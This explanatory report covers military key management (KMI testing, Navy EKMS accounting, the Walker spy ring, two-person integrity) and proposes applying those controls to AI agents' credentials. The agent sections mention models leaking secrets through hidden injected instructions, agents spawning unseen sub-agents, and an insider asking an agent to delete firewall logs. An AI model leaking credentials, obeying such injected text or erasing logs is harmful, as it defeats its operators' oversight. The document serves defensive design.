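KMI replaces much of this with a central service that account managers reach over a network. NSA-run "core nodes" take orders, generate keys and archive records, and customers deal with a part called the storefront. Local workstations can still make traditional keys when they are cut off from the storefront. Managers sign in with a hardware token, a USB device that proves their identity, and can use only the functions their roles allow.

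The biggest change to delivery is over-the-network keying, which lets suitable cipher equipment receive its key directly from the storefront or from an account's workstation. This saves trips to remote or dangerous places. It also departs from the old Tier 3 rule, because a key from the storefront no longer has to go through the local account. The human check therefore has to happen earlier, when someone registers the device and approves what it may receive.

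The transition has been slow. Under the plan DOT&E described in 2020, Increment 3, the third stage of KMI, would take over key delivery from EKMS Tiers 0 and 1. The NSA expects to decide on full deployment of that stage no earlier than fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

### How KMI has performed in tests

KMI has mostly performed its basic functions in tests since 2013, but the staff, training and support around it have often fallen short. DOT&E records that the program breached its cost and schedule limits in January 2012 and had to undergo a formal review. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff declared the program essential to national security, and the Pentagon recertified it to Congress.

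Testers tried the system at 13 service and agency locations in early 2013. DOT&E then judged it effective, suitable and secure. Roughly, a system is "effective" if people can accomplish their mission with it, and "suitable" if they can keep it working with the support and training available. But the hardware tokens were still unreliable, and inadequate backup power had contributed to outages. The Pentagon approved full production that June.

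A test in the summer of 2017 again showed weaknesses in KMI's support. DOT&E found the system suitable for daily operations but not for long-term sustainment. The training system could be unavailable for a few hours to several days of a two-week class. The program had also scheduled four operational tests in 13 months, which DOT&E said was "exhausting the Service users and test team".

The NSA approved full deployment of the second stage in November 2019, after DOT&E reported on another round of testing that spring. A year later, DOT&E still found recurring staff shortages. Staff at the NSA help desk for defence agencies and outside users didn't know the system well enough, and their turnover was high.

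Work on Increment 3 then ran late. DOT&E's *Key Management Infrastructure (KMI)*, a review of fiscal year 2023, lists hardware supply problems, system configuration problems and growing requirements. The NSA raised the number of planned software releases from eight to ten and reset the schedule. The program also departed from its approved test strategy. Its test laboratory did not match the live system, so a fault could go unnoticed in testing and appear only when users depended on the software.

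Testers examined the updated hardware and software between October 2024 and January 2025. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated the system effective because users could order, generate and transfer keys. The one exception was over-the-network keying, which worked until an upgrade broke the connections. DOT&E also rated the system not suitable, citing numerous problems with support, training and sustainment, including poor handling of trouble tickets.

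The full cyber assessment had not yet taken place. Testers ran a user test of Releases 1 to 7 in the summer of 2025 and a smaller operational assessment that November, and planned a fuller test for fiscal year 2026. No results from that fuller test seem to be public yet. The unclassified reports leave out most of what DOT&E knows about KMI's resistance to attack, so the public record is a better guide to whether the system works than to whether an enemy could break in.

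### Keeping the secret away from the agent

The sources on keys deal with radios and human users, so applying their methods to AI agents is an inference. Benign fill looks like the strongest candidate, because an agent's model doesn't need to see its credential, just as a soldier doesn't need to see the key in a radio.

A language model can repeat anything in the text it receives. If that text includes a password or private key, the model might put it in a log by mistake or give it to an attacker who has hidden instructions in a document. Telling the model to keep the secret helps only as long as the model follows that instruction, so it is safer never to give it the secret.

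A signing service can do this. In the earlier example, an agent looks up generator parts for a captain. The model writes a request to read the spare-parts table, and ordinary software passes it to the signing service, which runs on a separate computer or a security chip and holds the agent's private key. The service identifies the agent, checks the request against its permissions, and returns a signature. The software then sends the signed request to the database, and the model receives only the records.

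The same protection has to cover any access token the agent obtains. If the software puts a bearer token in the model's text, the model can leak it and give others access, even though the private key is safe. The software should keep the token and attach it to requests itself. Storing the secret in a nearby file or in the same program's memory isn't enough, because many agents can run commands on their host computer and might find it there.

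Key delivery is easier for agents than for radios in one respect. All the radios on a traditional net need the same key, so someone has to deliver it to them. An agent can have its own private key, generated inside the signing hardware and never moved. Only the public key has to be sent, and it doesn't need to be secret. However, proof that the public key belongs to the right agent does need a trusted route. One possible solution, based on the seed key, is that the sponsor who vouches for the agent could give the hardware a single-use enrolment code that can only register the new public key. Because the code works only once, it would be useless to a thief who found it after enrolment.

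This design prevents copying, but an attacker who controls the agent can still ask the service to sign things. Similarly, an enemy who captures a military radio may be unable to extract its key, but can listen and transmit until the rest of the net changes to a new key.

Even so, taking over an agent is usually less useful to an attacker than stealing its key. A copied key works from any computer that can reach the target, long after the attacker has lost access to the agent. An attacker who controls the agent but has no copy of the key must send every request through the service, where the owner can limit the number of requests, refuse unusual ones, or stop signing altogether.

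The service can refuse a request only on the basis of the data it receives. Software often sends a signing device only a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the full message. A 32-byte hash looks equally random whether the message is a request to read one record or delete a thousand. To enforce a rule about actions, the service must receive the full request, interpret it, and calculate the hash itself. This makes the service more complicated and therefore harder to secure.

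Like an identity provider's signing key, the service also concentrates risk, and every agent that relies on it stops if it fails. KMI's over-the-network keying had trouble when a routine upgrade cut devices off from their keys, but units could still move keys by older methods. An organisation that depends on agents would need a similar fallback, perhaps a second service or staff who can do the urgent work by hand.

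In reports from 2021 and 2023, DOT&E judged the part of the department's public key infrastructure that issues certificates to machines ("non-person entities") "not survivable" against attackers of moderate capability. The program office has since mitigated all but one of the problems, but it ran no further operational cyber tests of that part before the NSA declared full deployment in April 2025. Protecting an agent's private key in hardware would help little if an attacker could obtain a valid certificate for his own agent.

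### Separating approval, issue and use

The division of roles in key delivery could help with that risk. The officer responsible for a mission could approve what the agent may do, a separate office could issue the credential, and the agent could only use it. If the issuing system required a valid approval each time, an attacker who took over the agent could not expand its powers, and a corrupt issuer could not invent a mission to justify a new credential. As with KMI's security officer, whoever keeps the audit records should have no other role.

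This matters most when agents create other agents. An agent that starts a helper, decides what it may access and gives it a token has approved, issued and used a credential in a few seconds. Under a COMSEC-style division of roles, the agent could request a credential for the helper, but something outside the agent's control would have to grant it.

A human asked to approve every short-lived credential would soon start approving requests without reading them, which NIST warns about. Military key managers avoid entering the same request every time by keeping the controlling authority's distribution authorisation on file and storing a profile of the keys each user should receive on the workstation. For agents, a human could approve a profile of permitted data and actions in advance, and software could issue short-lived credentials within it. A request outside the profile would go back to the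 human.

How much control this provides depends largely on how broad the profile is. The issuing software can check a request against "Read spare-parts records for this brigade during this exercise", but "Access logistics systems as needed" would allow almost any request, and the three roles would then add paperwork but little control. Military key managers can define the scope more easily because a key belongs to a particular net and the planner already knows which stations are on it.

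## How is every key accounted for?

The US Navy gives each key a name and usually a number, gets a signature when the key changes hands, and regularly compares each unit's records with those of an outside office. These checks are good at revealing a missing key, but they can't detect a key that someone has copied and put back. The Walker spy ring used that weakness to sell Navy keys to the Soviet Union for 17 years. A register of AI agents' credentials would also fail to detect copying, although a copied credential is easier to catch when a thief uses it.

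### Names, numbers and codes

The Navy manual *EKMS-1E* uses "USKAT D 2333 BC 18" as an example. "USKAT D 2333" is the short title, which stays the same from one issue of the key to the next. "BC" is the edition, a particular issue with its own dates of use. "18" is the serial number, which distinguishes this copy from others of the same edition.

An edition on paper tape usually holds many keys and comes in a canister. Each segment of the tape carries a two-letter code. The first letter shows how many different keys the canister contains and how many copies of each. "A" means 31 keys with one copy each, while "Z" means 15 keys with five copies each, or 75 segments. The second letter shows how long each key lasts, so an "AA" tape has one key for every day of a long month. Anyone who checks an opened canister can work out how many segments should be left.

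The agency that produces an item assigns it an accountability legend code, which sets the minimum standard for tracking it. The central office of record, which is outside the unit, records some items in its master list. For others, the unit keeps its own records.

| Code | Form | Who tracks it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical | Central office of record | By serial number, from production to destruction |
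| 2 | Physical | Central office of record | By quantity, from production to destruction |
| 4 | Physical | The unit, once the central office has a record of the first receipt | By quantity |
| 6 | Electronic | Central office of record | Continuously, from production to destruction |
| 7 | Electronic | The facility that generated it | Through local records |

The code is independent of the item's classification. Classification sets how people must store an item and who may access it, while the code sets how they track it. A top secret key and an unclassified cipher machine may both have code 1. A secret key can have code 7, in which case it needs a safe and cleared users but no entry in the central records.

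The Navy encourages accounts to generate their own code 7 keys for nets of ten or fewer stations, probably because central tracking takes work at every step and losing a key for a small local net affects few people.

A unit can't choose a less strict code to save work. If it converts a physical key to electronic form, code 1 becomes code 6 and code 4 becomes code 7, so a centrally tracked key stays centrally tracked. Managers can use a report to correct mistakes in codes, but not to make a code less strict. However, keys that units make with field generators instead of the standard key processor have no code.

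### One key's path through the books

Suppose USKAT D 2333 BC 18 is a secret key tape with code 1, and a ship will use it in March. The ship is invented, but the steps follow the manual. The Navy has been phasing out paper tape for US-only nets, but a physical object makes the system easier to follow.

1. The NSA's distribution authority ships the tape to the ship's account by courier, with a transfer report listing the contents. The sender remains accountable for the tape while it travels.
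2. Two people open the package, look for signs of tampering, and compare the contents with the report. Within three business days, the account manager sends a receipt to the sender and the central office. The ship's account is now accountable for the tape.
3. In February, the manager issues the tape to the radio room, where an operator signs a hand receipt. Without special permission, this can't happen more than 30 days before the key's month of use. The central office still lists the tape under the ship's account, so only the hand receipt shows who on board has it.
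4. Each new watch in the radio room checks the tape against a list when it takes over.
5. The operators use one segment a day and record the destruction of each on a local form.
6. When the whole edition is gone, the account reports its destruction to the central office, which removes it from the ship's holdings.

If no receipt arrives after step 1, the account gets reminders (the Navy calls them tracers) 30, 40 and 50 days after the shipment. It must answer each with a more urgent class of message than the last. If the sender hears nothing within 60 days of the first tracer, it must file an incident report. A package that vanished unnoticed could therefore go unreported for 90 days, long enough for the key inside to come into use and expire.

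Suppose that in April the tape isn't in the safe, and nobody can find a record of its transfer or destruction. The Navy treats the tape as missing and requires an incident report. The manager can take it off the account's books only with a "relief from accountability" report, which needs approval from a higher authority. The books would look the same whether an operator destroyed the tape properly and forgot to sign for it or a spy stole it.

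Electronic keys go through a similar process, and software writes most of the records. If someone loads a key into a fill device without using that software, the record must include the key's title, edition and number, the number of copies made, the people who issued and received it, and the device's serial number. If the device is lost, the manager can work out which keys were on it and whom to warn.

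### Inventories and audits

Every Navy account must inventory its COMSEC material twice a year. The central office sends inventory requests on a schedule based on the account's number, so account 123456 receives requests in January and July. The inventory compares the central records with the unit's records, and the unit's records with what is in the safe.

The central office first compares its records with the account's. The account has 30 days to send in its electronic list and must not wait for the material to be counted. The central office replies with a list of differences. An item is "short" if it appears only in the central records and "excess" if it appears only in the account's. The manager explains each difference by supplying the missing receipt, transfer report or destruction report. A Navy message lists as delinquent any account that hasn't settled every difference within 90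 days.

For the physical count, two people look at every item and check its title, edition and any serial number. The radio room can count the material it has signed for, but the manual encourages managers to see it themselves.

Every month, managers also compare their records with the central office's and have five working days to resolve any differences. A missing report is much easier to trace after a month than after six, when the people involved may have left the ship.

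Counting is a weaker check for electronic keys. One person, normally without a witness, reads through the list of keys on the account's workstation. This confirms that the database has the right entries, but there is no separate object to compare them with, and an unauthorised copy on another device wouldn't change the list.

A departing manager conducts a full inventory while the incoming manager witnesses it, and remains responsible until the central office has reconciled the results. The incoming manager has a strong reason to check carefully, because they will soon have to deal with any gap that both managers miss. The Navy waives inventories that combat makes impossible, but the unit must complete one within 45 days after the combat situation ends.

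Each account also undergoes a formal audit every 24 months and assesses itself every six months using the auditors' manual. Before an audit, it can request an informal training visit, and the Navy pays for one visit per cycle. The visit's results go only to the unit and the Navy's central COMSEC office, unless the unit chooses to share them. A manager can therefore ask for help with a problem without immediately reporting it to the rest of the chain of command.

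All of this makes it hard to lose a key without anyone finding out. But a unit could have every receipt in order and pass every audit while a trusted member photographed the keys.

### The Walker spy ring

John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in late 1967 and offered to sell secrets. He brought an NSA document listing the next month's settings for the KL-47 cipher machine, according to USNI News (2014), the US Naval Institute's news service. The KGB's chief in Washington already had some NSA papers from another spy. He compared their markings and format with those of Walker's key list and concluded that the list was genuine.

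Future settings were especially valuable because, with next month's list and a working copy of the machine, the Soviets could read new messages as the Navy sent them. A list of past settings let them decrypt only messages they had already recorded.

In the mid-1970s Walker recruited Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman, and then retired from the service in 1976. Whitworth became the ring's main source of keys. Walker also brought in his brother Arthur, who worked for a defence contractor, and his son Michael, a sailor on the aircraft carrier *Nimitz*.

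According to Station HYPO, a blog about the history of naval codebreaking, Whitworth photographed manuals for two cipher systems, the KW-7 and KWR-37, along with key lists and publications for five others. The blog also says that after North Korea seized the spy ship USS *Pueblo* in 1968, the NSA issued a modified KW-7 because too many units relied on the machine to replace it. The agency assumed that daily key changes would keep messages safe. That was reasonable for a captured machine, but Walker was also selling keys, and when the NSA distributed manuals for the modified machine, he sold a copy of those too.

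For part of his career Whitworth was also in charge of the accounting. On the supply ship USS *Niagara Falls* he was the custodian of the ship's cryptographic material, a job the Navy now calls account manager. He was responsible for the receipts, inventories and destruction records, and had a legitimate reason to handle the keys. He could photograph a key list for the Soviets and return it to the safe, where the next inventory would find the right title, edition and serial number. The crew could later destroy the list on schedule and file an accurate report, and none of these records would show that the Soviets had a copy.

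The rule that two people must handle top secret keys is meant to address this weakness by preventing anyone from being alone with the key long enough to copy it.

People, not inventories, exposed the ring. In 1984 someone using the name "RUS" began writing to the FBI. *Spy Ring* (Blum, 1986) describes a newspaper notice in reply that offered to meet the writer in Ensenada, Mexico. The government later alleged that RUS was Whitworth. Separately, Walker's former wife, Barbara, contacted the FBI, which opened its case that November, according to *Windflyer* (Andress and Batvinis, 2015). Agents arrested Walker on 20 May 1985, after he had left classified papers at a roadside (ClearanceJobs, 2022).

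Walker pleaded guilty that October. In return for a lighter sentence for his son, he agreed to testify against Whitworth and tell investigators what he had sold. In November 1986, Walker received two life terms plus ten years, to run concurrently, according to pages from a counterintelligence history posted by Cipher Machines and Cryptology. Arthur Walker also received a life sentence. Whitworth received 365 years in prison and a $410,000 fine.

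The damage is hard to measure from public sources. The same history reports that a senior KGB official told Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1985, that the information would have been "devastating" to the United States in a war. This evidence is second-hand, and Yurchenko returned to the Soviet Union after about three months. Andress and Batvinis quote a high-ranking American intelligence official who wrote of "unprecedented damage". Neither statement shows how many messages the Soviets read or what they did with them. The two countries never went to war, so the predicted wartime damage was never directly tested.

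Accounting records are still useful after a theft of this kind. A hand receipt can't prove that someone copied a key, but it shows which keys a suspect had and when. Investigators can then treat the traffic those keys protected as exposed, instead of suspecting every message the Navy sent. *EKMS-1E* gives this as one reason for keeping hand receipts for fill devices.

### What to count when the user is an AI agent

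No official source seems to say which part of an AI agent should be the accountable item, so what follows is an inference from the Navy's system. The candidates are the model version, the running instance, the session and the credential.

Model versions are a poor unit to count because one model can power thousands of agents with very different permissions. Running instances are a better unit, but an instance might exist for only a few minutes, and a busy server could start and stop hundreds in an hour. Counting sessions would track uses of a credential rather than the credential itself, like counting radio messages instead of keys.

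The credential is the best candidate. It determines what the agent can reach. Someone has to issue it and can record it then, and revoking it can give the record a definite end. The other three are still worth recording, but as details in the credential's entry or in the logs.

The Navy's naming system then fits reasonably well:

| Part of the key's record | Navy example | Equivalent for an agent | Invented example |
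|---|---|---|---|
| Short title | USKAT D 2333 | An approved job and its permissions | Spare-parts reader, 2nd Brigade |
| Edition | BC | The approved combination of model, instructions and tools | Release 4 |
| Serial number | 18 | One credential, issued to one running agent | 18 |
| Segment | One day's key | One short-lived token | Token valid from 09:00 to 09:10 |

If the brigade replaced the agent's underlying model, the job would keep its title but get a new edition, and credentials from the old edition would stop working. This partly settles which changes to an agent should require a new certificate. A new edition of a Navy key serves exactly the same purpose as the last one, but an agent with a new model may behave differently, so someone would need to test each new edition of an agent before issuing its credentials.

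The last row of the table has the most effect on the size of the central records. In the Navy's system, the central office tracks the whole edition, and the ship records what happens to each daily segment. Similarly, a central registry could list an agent's long-lived credential, while the server that issues ten-minute tokens keeps its own log of them. Otherwise the registry would fill up with tokens that expire before anyone can review them.

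As with electronic keys, the serial number is reliable only if nobody can copy the credential, so the agent's private key belongs in hardware that won't export it.

### Comparing the registry with the agents actually running

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend something close to a COMSEC inventory in their May 2026 guidance. Organisations should keep a trusted registry, tie each agent's identity to the roles it may perform, and periodically reconcile the registry with "the live set of agents". They should also log changes in identity and privileges and audit those logs for impersonation and mistakes. The guidance doesn't specify how often to reconcile the registry or who should keep it.

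The registry and the running agents can differ in both directions, as with the Navy's lists of short and excess items. An entry with no running agent may be a forgotten credential that still works, which the owner should probably revoke. A running agent with no entry is more worrying, because someone may have bypassed the registry or another agent may have created it as a helper. The agencies warn that agents can start sub-agents in ways their operators don't always see.

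When a Navy unit creates its own key, it writes a generation report that three people sign. If the key will have code 6, the unit needs the central office's approval first. Collecting three signatures would take far too long for a helper agent that finishes its work in a minute, but the issuing server could write the registry entry before releasing the helper's credential, so that every working credential has a record.

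A registry of agents could be stronger than the Navy's books in one respect. A radio will encrypt with any suitable key, even if nobody has recorded it. A database can check the registry before it answers a request, and the agencies want systems to refuse any agent that isn't listed. The system would then stop an unregistered agent immediately, so nobody would have to wait for an inventory months later to find the missing record. But the registry, like a signing service, would concentrate risk.

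The comparison works only if the two lists come from different sources. If the tool that creates agents also supplies the list of running agents, any agent it fails to record will be missing from both. The list of running agents should come from server and network logs, which the agents and their builders can't edit. The Navy gets similar independence by having an outside office keep the master record.

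Even a well-kept registry would not reveal that an administrator had copied an agent's private key, as Whitworth copied military keys. The registry entry would stay the same, and anyone using the copy would appear to be the registered agent.

But a stolen credential is harder to use secretly than a stolen cipher key. The Soviets could listen to Navy broadcasts and decrypt them without leaving a trace on American equipment. Someone who steals an agent's credential has to present it to a service, and the service can log the request. Suppose an agent's signing hardware recorded 40 signatures on Tuesday, but the parts database received 43 requests with valid signatures from that agent. Either one of the logs is wrong or someone has a copy of the key.

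WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, includes an optional counter based on the same idea. The device increases the counter each time it signs. If the counter fails to rise, the service's operator has reason to suspect that the key was copied. Neither method would detect an attacker who manipulated the agent, because the hardware and the database would both record 43 requests.

### Keeping records of 3,000 new agents a day

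The Pentagon's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, gives some idea of the scale. Google announced the platform's agent-building tool on 10 March 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *Gemini for Government*). By mid-April, about 35 days later, staff had built 103,000 agents, according to Breaking Defense. That is about 2,900 a day. A Pentagon official quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) spoke of 100,000 agents in two weeks, or about 7,100 a day, but the March launch date fits the slower rate better.

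If registering an agent by hand took five minutes, registering 2,900 a day would take about 240 hours of work, or 30 clerks on eight-hour shifts. A department with 3 million staff could spare that many. Recording every use would be harder. Breaking Defense reported an average of 180,000 sessions a week, or nearly 26,000 a day, and recording them at five minutes each would take about 270 clerks.

The greater problem is delay. The Navy allows three business days for a receipt, but an agent's token may last ten minutes. By the time a clerk had recorded the token, the agent could have finished its work and passed the results to other agents. The system that issues the credential therefore has to record it automatically at the moment of issue.

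These figures are a test of the method, not a forecast for secret networks.

Ownership is another problem, because an agent's creator may not be the only person who comes to depend on it. In its notice *Launch of Agent Designer*, the Department of War (the Pentagon) told staff that they could share their agents with their teams, so an agent may still be in use long after its creator has moved to another post. The Navy normally requires anyone who has signed for key material to return it if they transfer, retire or go away for more than 30 days, and the manager then reissues it to someone else. If an electronic key can't be returned, the new holder signs for it where it is. An agent's credential could likewise expire unless a new owner accepted responsibility for it.

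Recording every credential automatically doesn't require a central office to watch them all. The Navy's legend codes suggest a sensible division:

- **Central tracking, one by one**, for credentials that can change network defences, approve payments, affect weapons or issue other credentials.
- **Local tracking** for credentials that only read a unit's own records.
- **A log entry** for each short-lived token.

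As with keys, how closely an agent is tracked should not depend only on the network's classification. An agent that approves payments on an unclassified network may need closer tracking than one that reads a single parts table on a secret network. The agent on the secret network would still need stronger protection for its data and private key.

If one agent in a hundred needed to be tracked centrally, the office would follow about 1,000 of the 103,000 agents. That share is only a guess, but with that few, people could investigate every discrepancy instead of letting software close them.

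The office that approves an agent's permissions should also set the agent's tracking level, and the agent's builder should not be able to lower it. The level would need to be reviewed whenever the permissions expanded. A traditional key normally does the same job until it expires, but an agent that starts by reading parts records may later be given permission to order parts.

Local tracking could also hide a risk that builds up across units. One person might own 50 harmless-looking agents in different brigades, which together could read most of an army's supply records. The central office could notice this with an approach like Code 2, under which it tracks items by quantity instead of by serial number. Each unit could report how many agents each person owns and which databases those agents read, and the central office could combine the reports.

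## Why must two people handle a top secret key?

Someone alone with a key can photograph it and put it back, and no inventory will reveal the copy. The US armed forces try to prevent this by requiring a second authorised person whenever anyone handles a top secret key. The second person must also know the job well enough to notice when something is wrong. In a similar scheme for the Pentagon's cloud computers, the second person often lacked that skill. The skill would matter at least as much if the rule covered AI agents.

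### Two people and two combinations

The Navy manual *EKMS-1E* calls the rule two-person integrity. At least two authorised people must be present, "each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized security procedures" in the task at hand. They must keep the key and each other in constant view while the key is out of its safe.

The U.S. Air Force's *Communications Security (COMSEC) User Requirements* (1997) also describes a weaker arrangement, the no-lone zone, in which two authorised people only have to be in the same area as the material. The Air Force used these zones around machines with a physical top secret key installed. Loading or changing the key still required two-person integrity.

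When nobody is using the key, it is kept in a safe that takes two people to open. The lock needs two different combinations, and nobody may know both. The account manager might know combination A and the alternate manager combination B. Nobody may change both combinations, or test both after a change, because that person could then open the safe alone. If one person does learn both, the unit must change them, count the contents and report an incident.

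A unit also needs to open the safe if a manager falls ill, so it keeps a record of each combination, wrapped in foil and sealed in its own envelope. The Navy lets units store all these envelopes together in another container with a single lock, and doesn't require two people to handle them. This weakens the arrangement, because one person with access to that container could take both combinations. He would have to break the seals, which someone inspects at least once a month, so for these envelopes the Navy relies on detecting a theft afterwards.

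Two-person integrity applies to top secret key on paper, to fill devices and disks that hold it unencrypted, and to equipment from which someone could extract it. It can also apply to an empty fill device in the same room as a loaded cipher machine that allows extraction, because one person could use the device to pull out the key. Equipment needs no second person if it doesn't allow extraction or if it has a suitable lock over its key port.

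The Navy accepts several substitutes for a permanent pair of watchkeepers. A unit can put the equipment in a metal cage with two locks, fit two locks to the door of the room, or have someone watch it constantly by video. A keypad lock on the door isn't enough, because the Navy regards keypads only as a way of controlling who comes in.

The rule also covers the ignition key, a credential that unlocks a key processor. If the processor is cleared for top secret, two people must be present when someone creates an ignition key for an operator or administrator. Otherwise, a person acting alone could create a key that let him or a friend use the processor later.

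### Where one person is enough

Most keys don't need a second person. The Navy exempts keys classified secret or below from the two-person rule unless a higher command or local policy requires it. The ship's tape in the earlier accounting example was classified secret, so a lone operator in the radio room could photograph it without breaking the rule.

Marine tactical units, special forces, bomb disposal teams and similar groups are exempt from the two-person rule while exercising or operating in the field. So are communicators who travel with an admiral away from headquarters. On an airfield, two people must accompany a loaded fill device as far as the flight line, but one person can load the key into the aircraft. One crew member may also carry the device there alone in a box with two approved locks.

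These exemptions are understandable, even though a unit in the field is more likely to lose its keys to an enemy. Two-person integrity mainly protects against insiders, and a small team may not have two suitable people free. The Air Force kept a partial safeguard by requiring everyone who handled top secret key in the field to belong to its cryptographic access program, a special authorisation for people who work with keys. It also let one person carry top secret key locally in the NSA's tamper-evident packaging, provided a second person inspected the package on arrival.

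Material used to control nuclear weapons follows stricter rules, known as two-person control. This includes sealed authentication material, which lets forces check that an order is genuine, and permissive action links, which are coded locks that stop people from arming a weapon without authority. The Air Force's instruction leaves both out of its section on two-person integrity. Much of the detail isn't public, but unlike two-person integrity, the rules for sealed authentication material always require two people, even for a unit in the field.

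The extra caution makes sense because stolen authentication codes might help someone forge an order. The Air Force told units that in an emergency they should destroy used keys and future editions of nuclear codes first, and most other future keys last.

### When the armed forces adopted the rule

An NSA history released through the National Archives traces a 1988 decision "to emphasize two-person control" to the Walker spy ring. The word "emphasize" suggests that some form of the rule already existed, so 1988 is probably when it became a priority.

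When a key expired, the person in charge of it had 72 hours to destroy it. Walker and Whitworth copied the key cards before destroying them, an opportunity that a second person could have removed. Before the NSA had heard of Walker, a study led by its head of communications security, David Boak, had concluded that keys were highly vulnerable and needed better protection.

A few weeks after the arrests in 1985, the defense secretary set up the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices. Its report, *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), recommended that employees generally not work alone where top secret material was used or stored. It also suggested having two people present when anyone copied classified documents, as one of several ways to control photocopiers. The connection to the Walker case is fairly clear, although the commissioners avoided citing it because prosecutions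 were still under way.

The department already required two witnesses to sign a certificate when someone destroyed a top secret document. According to the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices, many parts of the department neither followed nor enforced this rule. Someone who saw nothing can easily sign afterward, which may be why two-person integrity requires constant view.

It's hard to say how much the rule would have hindered Walker. He would have needed a second person's help or inattention each time he copied a top secret key, which would have made the spying riskier, but he did recruit a friend, a brother and a son. Public sources don't show how many of the stolen keys were top secret, and the rule would not have covered the rest.

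### The NSA's attempt to pair its administrators

The NSA helped set the rules for handling keys, but until 2013 it let system administrators work alone on computers that held many secrets. Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents, by the Pentagon's later estimate.

That July the agency's director, Keith Alexander, announced a "two-man rule". An administrator would need another administrator present to access or move important information, and entering a server room would require two people. CBS News' *Officials say new anti-leak measures set at NSA* quoted Ashton Carter, then the deputy defense secretary, comparing the idea with the handling of nuclear weapons, where "We don't let people all by themselves do anything."

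Alexander warned that the change would take time. The agency had some 15,000 sites to fix, and some small ones had only one administrator. A month earlier, he had told Congress that the NSA had about 1,000 system administrators, according to The Washington Times (2013). If both figures are right, pairing all the administrators would make 500 teams, with an average of 30 sites each. Alexander didn't explain what counted as a site, but the agency couldn't keep two administrators at each one.

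Three years later, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven of the 40 security measures that the NSA had begun after the leak. Government Executive (2017) reported, when a redacted version came out, that the auditors chose the seven they thought mattered most for protecting the network from insiders.

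The NSA had fully carried out two of the seven measures, designing a new system of access levels for administrators and assessing how many administrators it had. It had only partly introduced two-person access to data centres and machine rooms. The Department of Defense Inspector General visited four sites and found unlocked server racks at three of them, in Texas, Utah and North Carolina. The agency had also only partly introduced two-stage authentication, which requires a single person to prove their identity in two ways.

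The NSA failed to carry out the other three measures. It had not fully installed technology to monitor privileged users, and it had not reduced the number of those users or of the people allowed to move data on removable media. It couldn't show how many privileged users it had started with because officials no longer had the spreadsheet they had used to count them. After making users reapply for their privileges, the agency treated the new total as a reduction, but the total then kept rising.

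The NSA agreed with the recommendations but said that it had acted quickly after a serious breach and that no single measure could remove the risk. That defense is reasonable, but the agency had told Congress in June 2015 that 34 of the 40 measures were complete, and the auditors found that some of those 34 were only partly done.

The audit tested whether two people controlled access to a room, not whether a second administrator checked each command, which was closer to what Alexander had promised. An administrator working over the network may never enter the server room, so locks and escorts would not stop him from copying files. Monitoring might have caught him, but it was one of the measures that had failed. AI agents also work over the network, so a rule about rooms would help even less against a misused agent.

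### Microsoft's digital escorts

In 2025 ProPublica described another two-person scheme, which Microsoft had used for nearly a decade to maintain Defense Department cloud systems. The department allowed only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents to handle its sensitive data, but many of the engineers who understood Microsoft's cloud lived in other countries, including China. Microsoft therefore paired these engineers with "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances.

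An engineer in China would take on a repair job and meet an escort in a video call. The engineer would briefly explain the task, such as changing a firewall or installing an update, and send the commands, which the escort would paste into the government system. The data was unclassified but sensitive, at Impact Levels 4 and 5. The GenAI.mil platform is also at Level 5.

Many escorts couldn't tell what the commands did. One contractor advertised the job from $18 an hour, with a secret clearance as the main requirement and technical skills only preferred. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," said an anonymous escort. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, said that if a harmful program were named "fix_servers.sh", an escort would have no idea what it did. But he thought an attacker could disrupt only a limited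 range of systems.

Lack of time doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The anonymous escort's team of about 50 people handled hundreds of requests a month, or fewer than 20 each. Some requests may have taken hours, but more time wouldn't help an escort who can't read code understand it.

Federal guidance on escorting maintenance workers already required escorts to be cleared, authorised and "technically qualified". Microsoft's scheme met the first two conditions much more reliably than the third. In COMSEC terms, two people had the work in constant view, but only the one being supervised could recognise a wrong procedure.

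Microsoft replied that its overseas staff had no direct access to customer data or systems and that escorts were trained to protect data and use the relevant commands. It also cited automated code reviews and an internal approval process called Lockbox, but declined to explain Lockbox in detail. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president, said that audit logs and other safeguards left "minimal" risk.

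These extra layers may well have stopped some attacks, and ProPublica found no evidence that an escorted engineer had ever carried one out. Much of its account of the escorts' daily work came from one anonymous employee. But Erickson acknowledged the central weakness on the record, saying that an escort couldn't prevent an engineer from doing harm and that the arrangement provided a recording and a witness.

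Microsoft said within days of the report that engineers in China would no longer support the department's cloud. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the end of the practice and ordered an outside audit. This removed the most obvious espionage risk, but it would not, on its own, help an escort judge commands from an engineer somewhere else.

### Two people for a powerful credential

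No official source seems to apply two-person integrity to AI agents, so the following is an inference. The best place to start is when someone issues a powerful credential or gives an existing one more power. This happens much less often than an agent uses its credential, and a mistake can affect everything the agent does afterwards. The Navy's two-person rule for ignition keys is a close precedent.

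Suppose a brigade wants its spare-parts agent to order parts as well as look them up. Under two-person integrity, the supply officer and a security specialist would both need to examine and understand the request, and the issuing server would not widen the agent's permissions until both had signed it. This differs from the separation of roles in key delivery, where one person approves and another issues, and the issuer can check that an approval exists without asking whether it is sensible.

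The server should tie each signature to the exact text of the request. Otherwise someone could get approval to order up to $5,000 of parts a month and then change the limit to $500,000. The signers also need to see the actual permissions. Signers who see only a friendly summary from the agent or its builder are in the same position as the escort looking at "fix_servers.sh".

An administrator who can reset both signers' passwords could log in as each of them and approve anything. This is equivalent to one person knowing both combinations to a safe, which the Navy's rules are meant to prevent. The organisation would need a different person to manage each signer's account, and neither manager should be able to change the issuing server's rules alone.

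Some individual actions would also need a second approval. Good candidates are those that are hard to undo, such as deleting logs, opening a firewall, making a payment or creating a credential for another agent. In the allied agencies' example, an insider asks an agent to "clean up the firewall logs". The insider has already approved the action by asking for it, so the agent would have to get the second approval from someone else who knows why the logs matter.

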